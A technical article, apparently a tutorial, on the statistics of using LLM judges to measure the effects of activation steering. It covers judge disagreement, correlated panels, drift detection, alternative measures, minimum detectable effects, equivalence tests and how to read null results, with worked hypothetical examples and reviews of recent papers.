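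### One set of tests, two judges

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. A language model played a user who pressed for closeness over as many as 12 turns or, in the control condition, a user who did not. Eight chatbots had 100 conversations each. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 (Judge A) and GPT-5.2 (Judge B), scored every reply on seven signals, such as returning affection. A score of 0 meant the reply maintained a boundary, 1 that it was neutral, 2 that it mildly encouraged attachment and 3 that it actively encouraged it.

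The simulated user applied three kinds of pressure, separately and together: treating the chatbot as a person, expressing attachment, and depending on it for decisions. The researchers chose the comparisons in advance. They later replaced the planned statistical test with a rank-based one, but they used the same test for both judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
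| Average score in the control condition | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Significant increases, all pressures together | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Significant increases, one pressure at a time | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Negative effects, one pressure at a time | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Highest chatbot average divided by lowest | 7.1 | 2.4 |

The judges ranked the eight chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but they disagreed about the direction of the effect in 7 of the 24 comparisons with a single pressure.

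The 0.98 describes differences between chatbots, whereas each test compares conversations with the same chatbot. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but the average within a single chatbot was only 0.47. As with the ICC, much of that drop occurs because conversations with the same chatbot resemble each other. A steering study also compares answers from one model, so an experimenter should calculate agreement within that model.

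Counting significant results can exaggerate a disagreement, because a tiny change in the estimate can push a result across the significance threshold. Very small effects can also change sign by chance. But six of Judge B's eight negative effects came from the two Claude models, which had negative effects under every kind of pressure, and chance is unlikely to explain that pattern.

### How a judge that rarely gives 0 can reverse an effect

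An invented example shows how the disagreement could arise. Each column of replies adds up to 100:

| Type of reply | Control | Under pressure | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 95 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal of closeness | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild encouragement | 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

In the control condition, Judge A's average is 5 × 2 / 100 = 0.10. Judge B gives every ordinary reply a 1, so its average is (95 + 10) / 100 = 1.05.

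Under pressure, five of the ordinary replies become mildly encouraging. Judge A scores each of these 2 points higher, but Judge B scores them 1 point higher because it had already given the ordinary reply a 1. Judge A's average rises by 0.10 and Judge B's by 0.05, so Judge B's slope is half of Judge A's for this change.

Another ten ordinary replies become refusals. Judge A gives both ordinary replies and refusals 0, so its average doesn't change. Judge B gives these ordinary replies 1 and refusals 0, so its average falls by 0.10. The total measured effect is therefore +0.10 with Judge A and 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 with Judge B.

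Singh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a floor effect, in which Judge B raised the control scores and left less room for an increase. Raising every score of 0 to a 1 would shrink effects, but it would reverse one only if the control replies had more 2s and 3s than the replies under pressure. Refusals would explain the reversals more simply. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 80 conversations under pressure, and 71 of them ended early because the model kept refusing.

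Singh and colleagues suspect that Judge B applied one clause of the rubric too widely. Under that clause, routine empathy towards a distressed user scores 1 instead of 0 on three of the signals. But Judge B's reading of ordinary replies is defensible, since the rubric defines 1 as neutral and helping with homework is neutral. The rubric needed an anchor for replies to users who had not asked for closeness. No human rated the conversations, so we can't tell which judge was closer to the truth. The researchers treat the order of the chatbots as solid and the effect sizes as specific to Judge A.

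### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

If two judges disagree, it is tempting to add seven more and take the average. The benefit depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) measured r for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for judges whose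 errors are equally and positively correlated.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, the experimenter needs human labels to find out which judge is best.

When all nine judges chose the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together, so unanimity was weaker evidence than it seems. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed and counted the majority label as correct.

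Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled several verdicts from the same judge and took the majority. On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation between a judge's errors across repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This model is a poor test of voting, because if a judge is right less than half the time, taking the majority of independent votes makes the result worse. The evidence from the other judges is stronger. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar, compared with 0.8 for predictions that allowed for the correlation. Panels that mixed model families also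 did worse than independent judges would.

All these judges chose labels or picked the better of two answers, so the correlations don't transfer directly to rubric scores. In a steering study, using more prompts already reduces the random errors, and a panel can't remove a shift that its judges share. If nine judges each add 1 point because the steered answers ramble, the panel's average is 1 point too high.

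Testing one additional judge carefully is therefore more useful than adding many untested ones. The second judge should come from a different model family and score the graded test set before it scores the study. A newer version of the first judge is a poor substitute. Yang and colleagues compared successive MiniMax releases on several datasets and found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine tests.

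If the two judges have different slopes on the graded set, the experimenter should divide each judged difference by that judge's slope before comparing them. With slopes of 0.2 and 0.6 for changes of this size, judged differences of +1 and +3 both imply a real change of 5 points. The judge with the slope of 0.2 adds little precision, because dividing by 0.2 makes its standard error five times as large.

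### Using fixed texts to detect a changed judge

If the judge model is updated without notice during a study, the scores can in effect come from two different judges. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the judge or the system being tested has changed. The experimenter sets aside texts with human ratings, called anchor texts (unrelated to the anchors in a rubric), and has the judge rescore them throughout the study. The texts and their human ratings stay the same, so a lasting change in the average gap between the judge's scores and those ratings must come from the judge.

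Li tested the method in simulated streams of 1,200 answers, using stored scores from real judges. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the average scores for chatbot answers by −0.8 to +7.2 points out of 100, depending on the rubric. When the judge had 200 anchor texts and rescored one after every fifth answer, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs. When it had 50 and rescored one after every twentieth answer, the method detected the replacement in only 4. On a second dataset, of summaries, the method detected the replacement in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set.

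In another test, the judge stayed the same but its prompt became stricter, which lowered most scores and could easily look like a decline in the system. Li's method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. These figures come from the setting with the longest waiting period, in which results from the anchor texts can override an alarm about the system for up to 300 further answers.

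The method's alarm for declines in the system itself was much less reliable. Li made the system worse on one rubric and one topic at a time by drawing answers the main judge had scored low. The monitor detected no declines in complexity in 20 runs on any topic, and it detected declines in verbosity in at most 25% of runs. In mathematics, it detected no declines on any of the four rubrics tested. On other topics, it detected declines in correctness and coherence in 80% to 100% of runs.

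The anchor texts monitor only the judge, so they did not cause these misses. The monitor saved money by scoring every answer with a cheap judge and only some with the main one. The cheap judge's scores correlated with the main judge's at 0.81 for correctness but only 0.23 for verbosity. A monitor may therefore raise no alarm because its judge can't detect the change.

An experimenter who scores all arms of a steering study in one shuffled session can compare them without anchor texts. Anchor texts become useful when a study takes weeks or when someone adds shams later. With 200 anchor texts and 6 points of judge noise, the change in their mean score between two rounds of scoring has a standard error of √(2 × 36 / 200) = 0.6 points. A shift of 1 point, as large as the effect in the hedging study, could therefore go unnoticed. The texts should span the scale, because the judge's scores can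 spread out or bunch together without changing the average.

Checking after every batch also requires a stricter threshold. In Li's simulations on chatbot answers, repeating an ordinary significance test after each new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

### Measures other than a rubric score

A measure that works differently from the first judge is less likely to share its errors. The main alternatives are sensitive to different changes:

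| Measure | Most sensitive when | What it can confuse with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one text at a time | The change is larger than the judge's rounding | Length, tone, damaged text |
| Comparing two texts side by side | The texts share most of their wording | Position, length, visible traces of steering |
| Trained classifier | Its training texts resemble the study's answers | Anything that accompanied the label in training |
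| Word count | The change uses words on the list | Length, other meanings of the same words |
| Answer probabilities | The change is too small to alter the written answer | Answer letters, order, wording of the options |

**Side-by-side comparison** lets the judge find the altered words directly and avoids rounding and crowding at the end of the scale. But even a perfect judge wouldn't always choose the steered answer. Suppose the vector adds 5 points of real hedging and, as assumed earlier, generation noise is 8 points per answer and variation between prompts is 5 points. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of √(128 + 25) = 12.4 points. If they are roughly normal, the steered answer is more hedged in about 66% of pairs.

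With 100 pairs, a share above about 60% would be significant, so a perfect comparison would usually detect this effect. A rubric judge with a slope of 1 would do about as well, so side-by-side comparison helps most when the rubric judge has a low slope for small changes. The experimenter should show each pair in both orders. In Yang and colleagues' test, even MiniMax-M2.7, a fairly accurate judge, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. The result is harder to interpret, because a 66% share could come from a small change in nearly every answer or a large change in some of them.

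**A trained classifier** learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text is hedged. Its scores are finely graded and usually the same each time it scores the same text. Its main weakness is the choice of training texts. If the experimenter trains it on the pairs that produced the steering vector, the vector and the classifier may both pick up an accidental feature of those pairs, such as longer sentences. It is safer to train the classifier on human-labelled answers from other prompts.

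**A word count** has no judge noise, so it can detect very small changes in how often a word appears. Suppose steering adds one "probably" to every third answer, and the difference in count between paired answers has a standard deviation of 1.5. Over 100 prompts, the average difference is 0.33 with a standard error of 0.15, which is statistically significant. A rubric judge that rounds to tens might miss this change. However, a vector can make a model write "probably" more often without making its claims more cautious, as in "you'll probably love this". Like the rubric, the count should allow for length, for example by counting per claim or per hundred words.

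To measure **answer probabilities**, the experimenter gives the model a question with fixed options, such as a hedged and an unhedged reply, and calculates how much steering changes the probability of each, without having the model write an answer. This can detect a shift from 20% to 22% that would leave the model's written choice unchanged. It is probably the most sensitive measure in the table, but it may not measure the behaviour at all.

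### When the probability follows the letter

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests whether a steering vector moves a model towards an answer's meaning or only towards the letter that labels it. The researchers asked four models to classify behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. They built the steering vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected.

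They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If a vector had moved the model towards "expected", it should now favour whichever letter carried that label. If it had moved the model towards C, it should still favour C. The table gives both effects as changes in log-probability, after subtracting the effect of random vectors:

| Meaning of A, B and C | Effect on the original letter | Effect on the intended meaning |
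|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The two effects were indistinguishable in the original format. The last two rows are the clearest test because every letter has a new meaning. In those rows, the model still moved strongly towards the old letters and slightly away from the intended meaning. A random-vector control doesn't reveal this problem because the effect does depend on the vector's direction.

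The result varies between models and tasks. When the researchers also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or numbers, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter, while the other three models followed the letter more than the meaning. On a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the vectors followed the meaning more closely under all five reassignments.

Answer probabilities can also differ from what a model writes. Researchers tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models and had three judges score the written answers from 0 to 10. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice measure by 0.48 but raised the written-answer score by 1.11 points. The refusal vector strongly increased the multiple-choice measure, but its effect on written answers was −0.13 (interval −0.54 to +0.18). The two tests used different steering strengths, which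 may explain part of the difference.

In the hedging study, the experimenter could make A the hedged reply on half the prompts and B on the other half, so that a constant preference for one letter would cancel out. The vector should also come from texts without answer letters, or from pairs where the hedged reply is A as often as B.

### A rule for disagreements

Testing two measures, like testing several rubric criteria, raises the chance of a false positive. If there is no real change, two independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% chance of producing at least one false positive. Before scoring the study, the experimenter should therefore name the main and second measures and state what each combination of results would mean.

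For the hedging study, the rubric judge could be the main measure, and side-by-side comparison by a model from another family could be the second. Each measure counts only if it detects the 5-point version in the graded test set. A measure shows an effect if the real vector clearly exceeds the sham vectors on it.

| Rubric judge | Side-by-side comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect in the same direction | The vector changes hedging, unless human ratings contradict both measures |
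| Effect | No clear effect | The effect is specific to the rubric judge until people confirm it |
| No clear effect | Effect | The study has not found a null result, and people must rate the answers |
| Effect | Effect in the opposite direction | The direction is unknown until people have rated the answers |
| No clear effect | No clear effect | The size of effect that the study can rule out depends on its precision |

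If one measure fails its positive control, the experimenter reports only the other and discloses the failure. If both fail, the study can't answer the question with these measures.

People should settle disagreements rather than a third judge, which may share the errors of one of the first two. The experimenter decides in advance how many prompts people will rate and draws them at random. Choosing only prompts on which the measures disagree would help find the cause of the disagreement, but it would bias the estimate of the average effect. If the human ratings are too imprecise to decide between the measures, the experimenter reports both results and leaves the question open.

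## Choosing the sample size and reading a null result

When neither measure shows an effect, the conclusion depends on how small an effect the study could have detected. The experimenter can estimate this from the noise in the unsteered answers before steering anything.

### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference in mean score that a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a result is significant if the average difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all such studies would land above that line and half below it. For 80% of them to land above it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its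 mean. For n paired prompts, this gives

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD / √n = 2.8 × SD / √n

where SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the hedging study, the SD is 15 points and n is 100, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 15 / 10 = 4.2 judge points.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, derives the same formula to find out which gaps on public leaderboards are too small for the number of questions. Solving it for n gives the number of prompts that a study needs to detect an effect of size d:

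n = (2.8 × SD / d)²

To detect an effect of 1 judge point, the hedging study would need (2.8 × 15 / 1)² = 1,764 prompts.

Many sample-size calculators assume unpaired samples, and adapting their results to paired data is risky. Kotawala tried five calculators and formulas on a comparison that needs 1,028 questions. Three of them gave 515 after the usual correction for pairing, because they return the sample size for one arm and the correction leaves out the noise in the other. Calculating the sample size directly from the SD of the paired differences avoids this mistake.

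The formula also assumes independent prompts. If 100 prompts consist of five versions each of 20 questions, the vector will probably affect versions of the same question in similar ways, so the study will contain less information than one with 100 separate questions. When Kotawala grouped the questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark by subject, the benchmark could not reliably separate 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, up from 4 without grouping.

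### More judge calls, more completions or more prompts

The variance of a paired difference in the hedging study is 225, made up of 25 for differences in the effect between prompts, 128 for generation noise and 72 for judge noise. The experimenter can reduce these parts in different ways:

| Design | Completions | Judge calls | Minimum detectable effect (judge points) | Equivalent real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
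| 100 prompts, one completion per arm, one judge call each | 200 | 200 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Five judge calls per text | 200 | 1,000 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Five completions per prompt and arm, each judged once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 400 prompts | 800 | 800 | 2.1 | 6.4 |

Rescoring the same texts helps least because it reduces only the judge noise. With five calls per text, the variance falls from 225 to 25 + 128 + 72/5 ≈ 167.

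New completions also reduce generation noise, as long as the model samples its answers. New prompts reduce all three parts. If the third design spread its 1,000 completions over 500 prompts instead, the minimum detectable effect would be 1.9 points. Extra completions per prompt are therefore mainly useful when suitable prompts are scarce.

Rescoring would help more with a noisier judge. If judge noise were 15 points per score instead of 6, five judge calls per text would lower the minimum detectable effect from 6.9 points to 4.4. Rescoring also makes sense when completions are expensive to generate, as with long agent transcripts. At the hedging study's noise levels, spending on a second judge call is better than spending on more prompts only if generating a completion costs over four times as much as judging it.

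The last column of the table converts changes in the judge's score into real changes in behaviour, using the invented results from the graded test set. In those results, a real change of 5 points raised the score by 1, and a real change of 10 points raised it by 5. A judged change of 4.2 is four-fifths of the way from 1 to 5, so it corresponds to a real change of about 9 points.

Using 400 prompts instead of 100 halves the minimum detectable effect in judge points but lowers the smallest detectable real change only from 9.0 to 6.4, because this judge's scores barely move for real changes of 5 points or less. Detecting a real change of 5 points would take the 1,764 prompts calculated above. If a better rubric raised the judge's slope at that size from 0.2 to 0.6 without adding noise, the same change would raise the score by 3 points, and 196 prompts would be enough, one-ninth as many.

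### Testing whether an effect is small enough to ignore

To claim that an effect is negligible, the experimenter must first set the smallest effect that would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing and justifying this limit before seeing the data. Suppose the experimenter in the hedging study decides that only an average change of at least 10 points would matter, which is two more qualified claims in an answer with 20 claims. A 10-point change corresponds to 5 points on the judge's scale.

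An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out an effect of +5 or more, and the other checks whether they rule out an effect of −5 or less. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% on its own side.

With an observed difference of 1 judged point and a standard error of 1.5, the 90% interval is 1 ± 1.645 × 1.5, or −1.5 to +3.5. A real change of 10 points corresponds to 5 judged points, which is outside the interval, so the test rules it out. The test can't rule out a real change of 5 points, which corresponds to 1 judged point. By interpolation, 3.5 judged points correspond to a real increase of about 8 points, so the test rules out any increase larger than that.

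*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports its null results along with the effect sizes they rule out. Zhang and Yang tested whether giving an old and a new version of a judge the same background facts would bring their scores closer together. The facts changed the gap by 0.060 standard deviations (95% interval −0.039 to +0.158), and the researchers add that the data exclude effects of 0.143 or more, the upper end of the 90% interval. This rules out an effect of 0.3, roughly the size of the gap in the two model families they tested, but not an effect of 0.1.

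The response table is also an estimate, which adds uncertainty to the conclusion. With 50 answers and one score per version, each judged change in the table has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Combining this with the steering study's standard error of 1.5 gives √(1.5² + 1.2²) = 1.9, which raises the smallest increase the study can exclude from about 8 points to about 9. This still assumes that the edits in the test set resemble the changes the vector makes. If the vector adds a kind of hedge that the judge registers half as strongly, a real change of 10 points would appear as 2.5 judged points, which the interval doesn't exclude.

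The response table covers only increases, so the claim about decreases also assumes that removing qualifications lowers the score as much as adding them raises it. If most unsteered answers already score close to 0, the average can't fall by 5 points. Until the experimenter has tested versions with fewer qualifications, it is safer to claim only that the vector does not raise hedging by 10 points or more.

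Comparing the real vector with the sham arms can make the test more precise. The real vector scored 0.4 points above the average random direction, with a standard error of 1.14, so the 90% interval for that difference runs from −1.5 to +2.3. The upper end corresponds to a real increase of 6.6 points. This comparison measures how much the vector adds to the effect of any push of the same size, which is a slightly different question.

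Showing that an effect is very small takes a large study. If the true effect were zero and the limit were 1 judged point, the experimenter would need about 1,930 prompts for an 80% chance of passing the test. With a limit of 5 judged points, 77 prompts would be enough.

Researchers may therefore prefer a generous limit, but a limit set in judge points can allow a larger real change than it appears to. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a limit of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, because 3 points is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between annotators. It also reports results for limits of 5 and 7. For the hedging judge, 3 judged points would correspond to a real change of 7.5. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), on simulating human behaviour with language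 models, instead derives the limit from how the result will be used. In a steering study, this means setting the limit as a change in behaviour first and then converting it to judge points.

The same paper points out that individual effects can cancel, giving an average effect of zero. In the hedging study, the vector's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the effects are normally distributed, the vector would change hedging by more than 5 points on about a third of the prompts even if the average were zero. An experimenter who cares about particular prompts, such as medical questions, has to test those separately.

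### Four questions about a null result

Before writing that a vector has no effect, the experimenter can ask four questions in order:

| Question | Conclusion if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did steering change the text? | Inconclusive about the vector, because only this setting failed |
| Did the judge detect a positive control as small as the effects that matter? | Unmeasurable with this judge |
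| Was the sample large enough to detect effects that matter? | Usually inconclusive, but check the interval |
| Does the 90% interval exclude effects that matter? | Inconclusive |

If all four answers are yes, the conclusion is "no effect larger than X", where X is the limit the experimenter fixed in advance.

Comparing the steered and unsteered texts answers the first question. If 80 of 100 steered answers are identical to the unsteered ones, a 10-point increase in the other 20 raises the average by only 2 points. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), steering at one fixed strength had exactly zero effect on the share of incorrect answers in two of seven runs. The zeros disappeared when the researchers scaled the strength to the size of each model's activations. But many of the steered answers they read then repeated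 the same few words dozens of times, so the next check was whether the model was still answering the question.

A judge can fail the second question even when it seems to understand the texts. Zhang and Yang had two versions of Mistral-Small score 300 research proposals, and the newer version gave 93% of them the same score. But it wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Changing the temperature did not help. Rewording the prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, which was still at least 42% below the older version's. This judge would probably have given slightly improved proposals the same scores, and using more proposals would not have solved the problem.

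In practice, whether a judge detects a change can depend on the amount of scoring. The hedging judge detects the 10-point version easily but needs repeated scoring to detect the 5-point version. The term "unmeasurable" fits a change that the judge still misses after enough scoring to make the noise in its scores small.

The third question matters most before the study. Once the data are in, the interval is a better guide because it shows which effects remain possible. The minimum detectable effect shows how many prompts a follow-up would need. The hedging study passes all four tests with a limit of 10 real points, provided the texts did change, but it is inconclusive with a limit of 5.

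The conclusion can be wrong even when all four answers are yes, if steering shifts the score in the opposite direction to the real effect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example. A student tests whether plainer wording improves the written feedback from an AI tool. The judge rewards length and plain wording is shorter, so the scores show no measurable effect. The student then labels 15 outputs per condition without knowing which condition each came from. Combining these labels with the judge's scores through prediction-powered inference shows that plain wording helps. The size of the bias was built into the example, so it demonstrates only that this can happen. A real study with 15 labels per condition would often be too imprecise to correct a small effect.

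### A null result that did not last

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether judges change their verdict when someone rewords the instruction. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks. Each judge saw each item under two wordings, and saw each wording twice. They calculated how often the verdict stayed the same after rewording and subtracted how often it stayed the same when the wording was repeated. A result of −0.05 means that rewording changed 5 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same wording did. They treated differences smaller than 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, but they set this limit after seeing the first judge's results.

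An earlier version of the study used three judges, all from one company, and reported a null result for factuality, where the judge decides whether a statement is accurate. The new version withdraws that conclusion. Across 24 judges, the average change in factuality score was −0.057, and only four judges fell within 0.02 of zero. The choice of judges may not fully explain the earlier null result, because the three original judges also show factuality losses of 0.030 to 0.044 in the new results, and all three intervals exclude zero.

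An early version of the benchmark produced a different kind of false null because it always put the correct candidate first when judges had to pick the better of two. A judge that answered "A" every time was perfectly consistent under any wording. The researchers now show each pair in both orders.

Choosing the more relevant of two passages is the task closest to a null result. The average loss was 0.034, and the loss was within the limit for 9 of 24 judges. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't report a null, because 13 of the 24 results were too imprecise to detect an effect as large as the one observed. Across all four tasks, this was true of 36 of 87 results, which they describe as uninformative rather than null.

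Their caution is justified, but the rule behind these counts is too crude. Comparing a result with its own minimum detectable effect only checks whether it is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero. Kotawala shows that this adds nothing to the p-value of a single comparison. Any result close enough to zero fails, however precise it is. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on the relevance task, the result was +0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to +0.022. Its minimum detectable effect is about 0.019, so the rule classes it as uninformative. Yet the 90% interval runs from roughly −0.003 to +0.019, just inside the limit of 0.02, so an equivalence test would narrowly support the claim that rewording makes no important difference to this judge. A more useful check is whether each comparison could detect an effect of 0.02, the size that matters.

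A difference near zero doesn't show that a judge is stable under rewording if it often gives different ratings when the prompt is identical. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating 63.0% of the time when the prompt was identical and 62.8% of the time after rewording, a difference of −0.002. With agreement already this low, there was little left for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, which excludes 11 of their 98 results.

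### Steering papers that report weak or absent effects

Many steering studies find that some vectors have little effect. The four questions help distinguish between the possible reasons, even though most of these studies were not designed to test for small effects.

In several studies, a strong effect elsewhere acts as a positive control. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) steered two models towards 36 writing styles and used GPT-4.1-mini to score the answers from 0 to 100. Steering worked well for formal tone and bullet points, while rhyme and screenplay style were among the weakest. The judge can evidently recognise the weak styles when they are obvious, because the researchers built each vector only from example answers that the same judge had scored above 50. It might still miss an answer with only one or two rhymes.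 Some of the weak styles may also have had poor settings, because the researchers tuned each vector's layer and strength on only five questions per setting.

The same researchers report that many vectors had weaker effects on summaries and emails than on short questions. But they also changed the judge, from GPT-4.1-mini with scores from 0 to 100 to GPT-4o with scores from −2 to 2. Some of the drop could come from the second judge having a lower slope on its scale. Having one judge score both sets of texts would help distinguish between these explanations.

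Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours. GPT-4.1 scored imitations of public figures an average of 51.4 out of 100 with steering and 89.1 with prompting. Even a judge that misses small changes could detect that 38-point gap. Precision matters more for the study's null result, a lack of meaningful correlation between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were and how well the vector worked (r = −0.045). With 50 behaviours, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its size was 0.39 or more. The 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to +0.24, so the result rules out a strong correlation but not a modest one.

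Two other studies report a positive result alongside a null one. In *The Steerable Self*, which tested personality traits in small Llama models, adding a vector raised the judge's average score by about 25% at the best layer, while two other methods produced no reliable change. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) steered models acting as judges. The intervention was about 50 times as effective as a random one when transferred between subject areas. When transferred from yes/no answers to ratings, it changed the score by only −0.002, within the ±0.005 that random interventions produced. The positive results rule out a broken method or an unresponsive measure, but not an effect too small for the measure to detect.

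*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, a test suite that compares 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour. No activation-steering method expressed the target concept better than prompting without also causing more side effects. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored concepts as 0, 1 or 2. This scale is coarse for a single answer, but averaging over hundreds of concepts recovers some of the detail.

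Combining several scores can hide the reason for a weak effect. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) reports that a Qwen model responded less to steering than Gemma and OLMo in every area tested. The judge rated fluency, instruction-following and the target concept from 0 to 2, and the researchers took the harmonic mean of the three, or zero if any rating was zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but would score 0 if the lowest rating fell to 0. Qwen's low totals could therefore reflect missing concepts or damaged text. For temperatures, the researchers also checked whether the target number appeared in the answer, which needs no judge.

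A small measured difference is not enough to show that two interventions have the same effect. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors and used trained classifiers to score the answers to 100 prompts. They treated two interventions as equivalent if Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, was below 0.2. Averaged over ten random directions, d was 0.119 and 0.131 for the two models. But for two independent sets of 100 answers, d has a standard error of about 0.14, so even an observed d of 0 would have a 90% interval of ±0.23, which is wider than the limit. Pairing the answers by prompt could narrow the interval, and averaging over directions also helps, but the whole interval would still have to fall within ±0.2 to show equivalence. In a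 further test on prompts like those used to build the vectors, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the model's next-token scores directly. For Qwen, adding the perpendicular direction moved these scores about as far as the steering vector had. They emphasise that this shift was only 0.67 to 0.73 times the distance between the scores produced with the steering vector and those produced with a random vector. Geometry alone would give a ratio of about 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length lie √2 times that length apart. The model's output had clearly changed, so the similar classifier scores show at most that the measured traits stayed the same.

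A result can also fall just short of significance. At strength 4, Jung and colleagues found changes in the expected direction when steering both towards and away from social events. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, but after correction for multiple tests both p-values were 0.0549. By the study's own rule, the effect is not established at that strength, but the data don't support calling it absent.

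The table lists checks these papers describe. If a check is missing, the result may have more than one explanation, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

| Study | Weak, absent or indistinguishable effect | Measure | Checks on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subbiah and colleagues | Some of 36 writing styles | GPT-4.1-mini, 0–100 | Coherence scores; earlier human validation on three other traits |
| Bas and Novak | Public figures and personas | GPT-4.1, 0–100, from token probabilities | Prompting scored on the same metrics; coherence and relevance scores |
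| *The Steerable Self* | Two of three steering methods | Judge scores | A third method that works |
| *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* | Transfer between answer formats | Score given by the steered model | Random interventions; transfer between subjects works |
| Yang and colleagues (SteerScope) | No activation method beats prompting overall | GPT-4o-mini, 0–2 | Prompting; vectors from shuffled labels; fluency and relevance scores |
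| *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* | Steering in Qwen | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0–2 | Search for the target number; two layers |
| Venkatesh and Kurapath | Added perpendicular directions | Trained classifiers | Next-token scores; random vectors |
| *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* | Two of seven runs at a fixed strength | Share of incorrect answers | Strength rescaled for each model; reading of sample texts |
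| Jung and colleagues | Steering at strength 4 | Event labels from GPT-6 Sol | Random vector; condition hidden from the labelling model |

Some of the open questions would be easy to settle. For example, Subbiah and colleagues found that conditional expressions were among the hardest styles to steer. A program that counts "if" in the steered and unsteered answers would show whether the steering vector adds a few conditionals that the judge's score does not reflect.

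## A published example: steering empathy in three models

*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) tested whether a direction that separates empathic from unempathic text in a model's activations can also be used to make the model's answers more empathic. The steering study combined most of the checks described so far, with two positive controls, random directions, three automatic measures and a human panel.

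### Two vectors and three automatic measures

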